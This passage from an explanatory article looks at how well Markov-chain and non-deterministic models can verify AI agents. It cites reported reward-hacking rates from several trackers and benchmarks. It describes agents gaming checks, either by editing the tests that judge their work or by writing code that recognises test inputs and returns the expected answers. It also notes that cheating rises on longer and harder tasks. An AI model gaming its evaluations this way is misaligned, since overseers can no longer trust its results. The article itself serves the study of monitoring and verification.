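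Wang and colleagues name the Markov assumption as a main threat to their results and note that their guarantee doesn't cover a poor choice of predicates. More runs would make the estimated transition probabilities more precise, but the next state could still depend on earlier states as well as the current one.

The monitor can also cause distribution shift. Its warnings add text to the prompt that was absent from the recorded runs, so the agent's later behaviour may no longer match the chain. *AgentGuard* (2025) learns an MDP while the agent runs and keeps updating it, which should help if the new behaviour occurs often enough for AgentGuard to learn it.

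A non-deterministic model with the same predicates covers every run even when history affects what happens next, because it includes each transition that some history allows. It also allows runs that combine steps from incompatible histories. Finding all the transitions is difficult, because 30 recorded runs won't contain every one that a language model can cause.

### What "may cheat" leaves out

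In a non-deterministic model, a transition for cheating shows only that an agent might cheat, not how often. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, compares the risks of leading models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a weakness in how its work is judged and scores well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates over 25 scenarios of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

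Both agents would get the same arrow, as the good and bad channels did. If runs are independent, the probability of cheating at least once in ten runs is 7.7% for the first agent and 99.995% for the second. Someone choosing between them, or deciding how many results to check by hand, needs these numbers. Even the low rate matters for an agent in constant use. According to Gray Swan's report, as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, so the rate to aim for is very close to zero.

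Engineers can prevent some kinds of cheating without knowing how often an agent would attempt them. If an agent could pass by editing the tests that judge its code, engineers can store the tests where it has no permission to write. A verifier can then prove that no agent ever changes them. But file permissions don't prevent an agent from writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

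The rates are specific to the scenarios in which Gray Swan measured them. If every scenario has the same number of runs, an average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean 0.8% in each, or 20% in one and 0% in the other 24. In the second case, an agent working in conditions like that one scenario would cheat in a fifth of its runs.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports a rate of 11% for the same model in CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. A researcher behind CheatBench told the outlet that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating, so the rate depends on the prompt as well as the task.

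*Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents real tools and tasks in which exploiting a loophole is easier than doing the work. According to Paper Notes' online summary of the study, agents exploited loopholes more often as chains of tasks got longer, and models with exploit rates near zero had higher rates on harder versions of the tasks.

An engineer who puts 0.8% into a Markov chain also has to decide which transition it belongs to, because it is a rate per run and one run may offer many chances to cheat. If a run has 20 independent chances, the rate per chance is about 0.04%. Using 0.8% for each chance would make the probability of cheating in a run about 15%.
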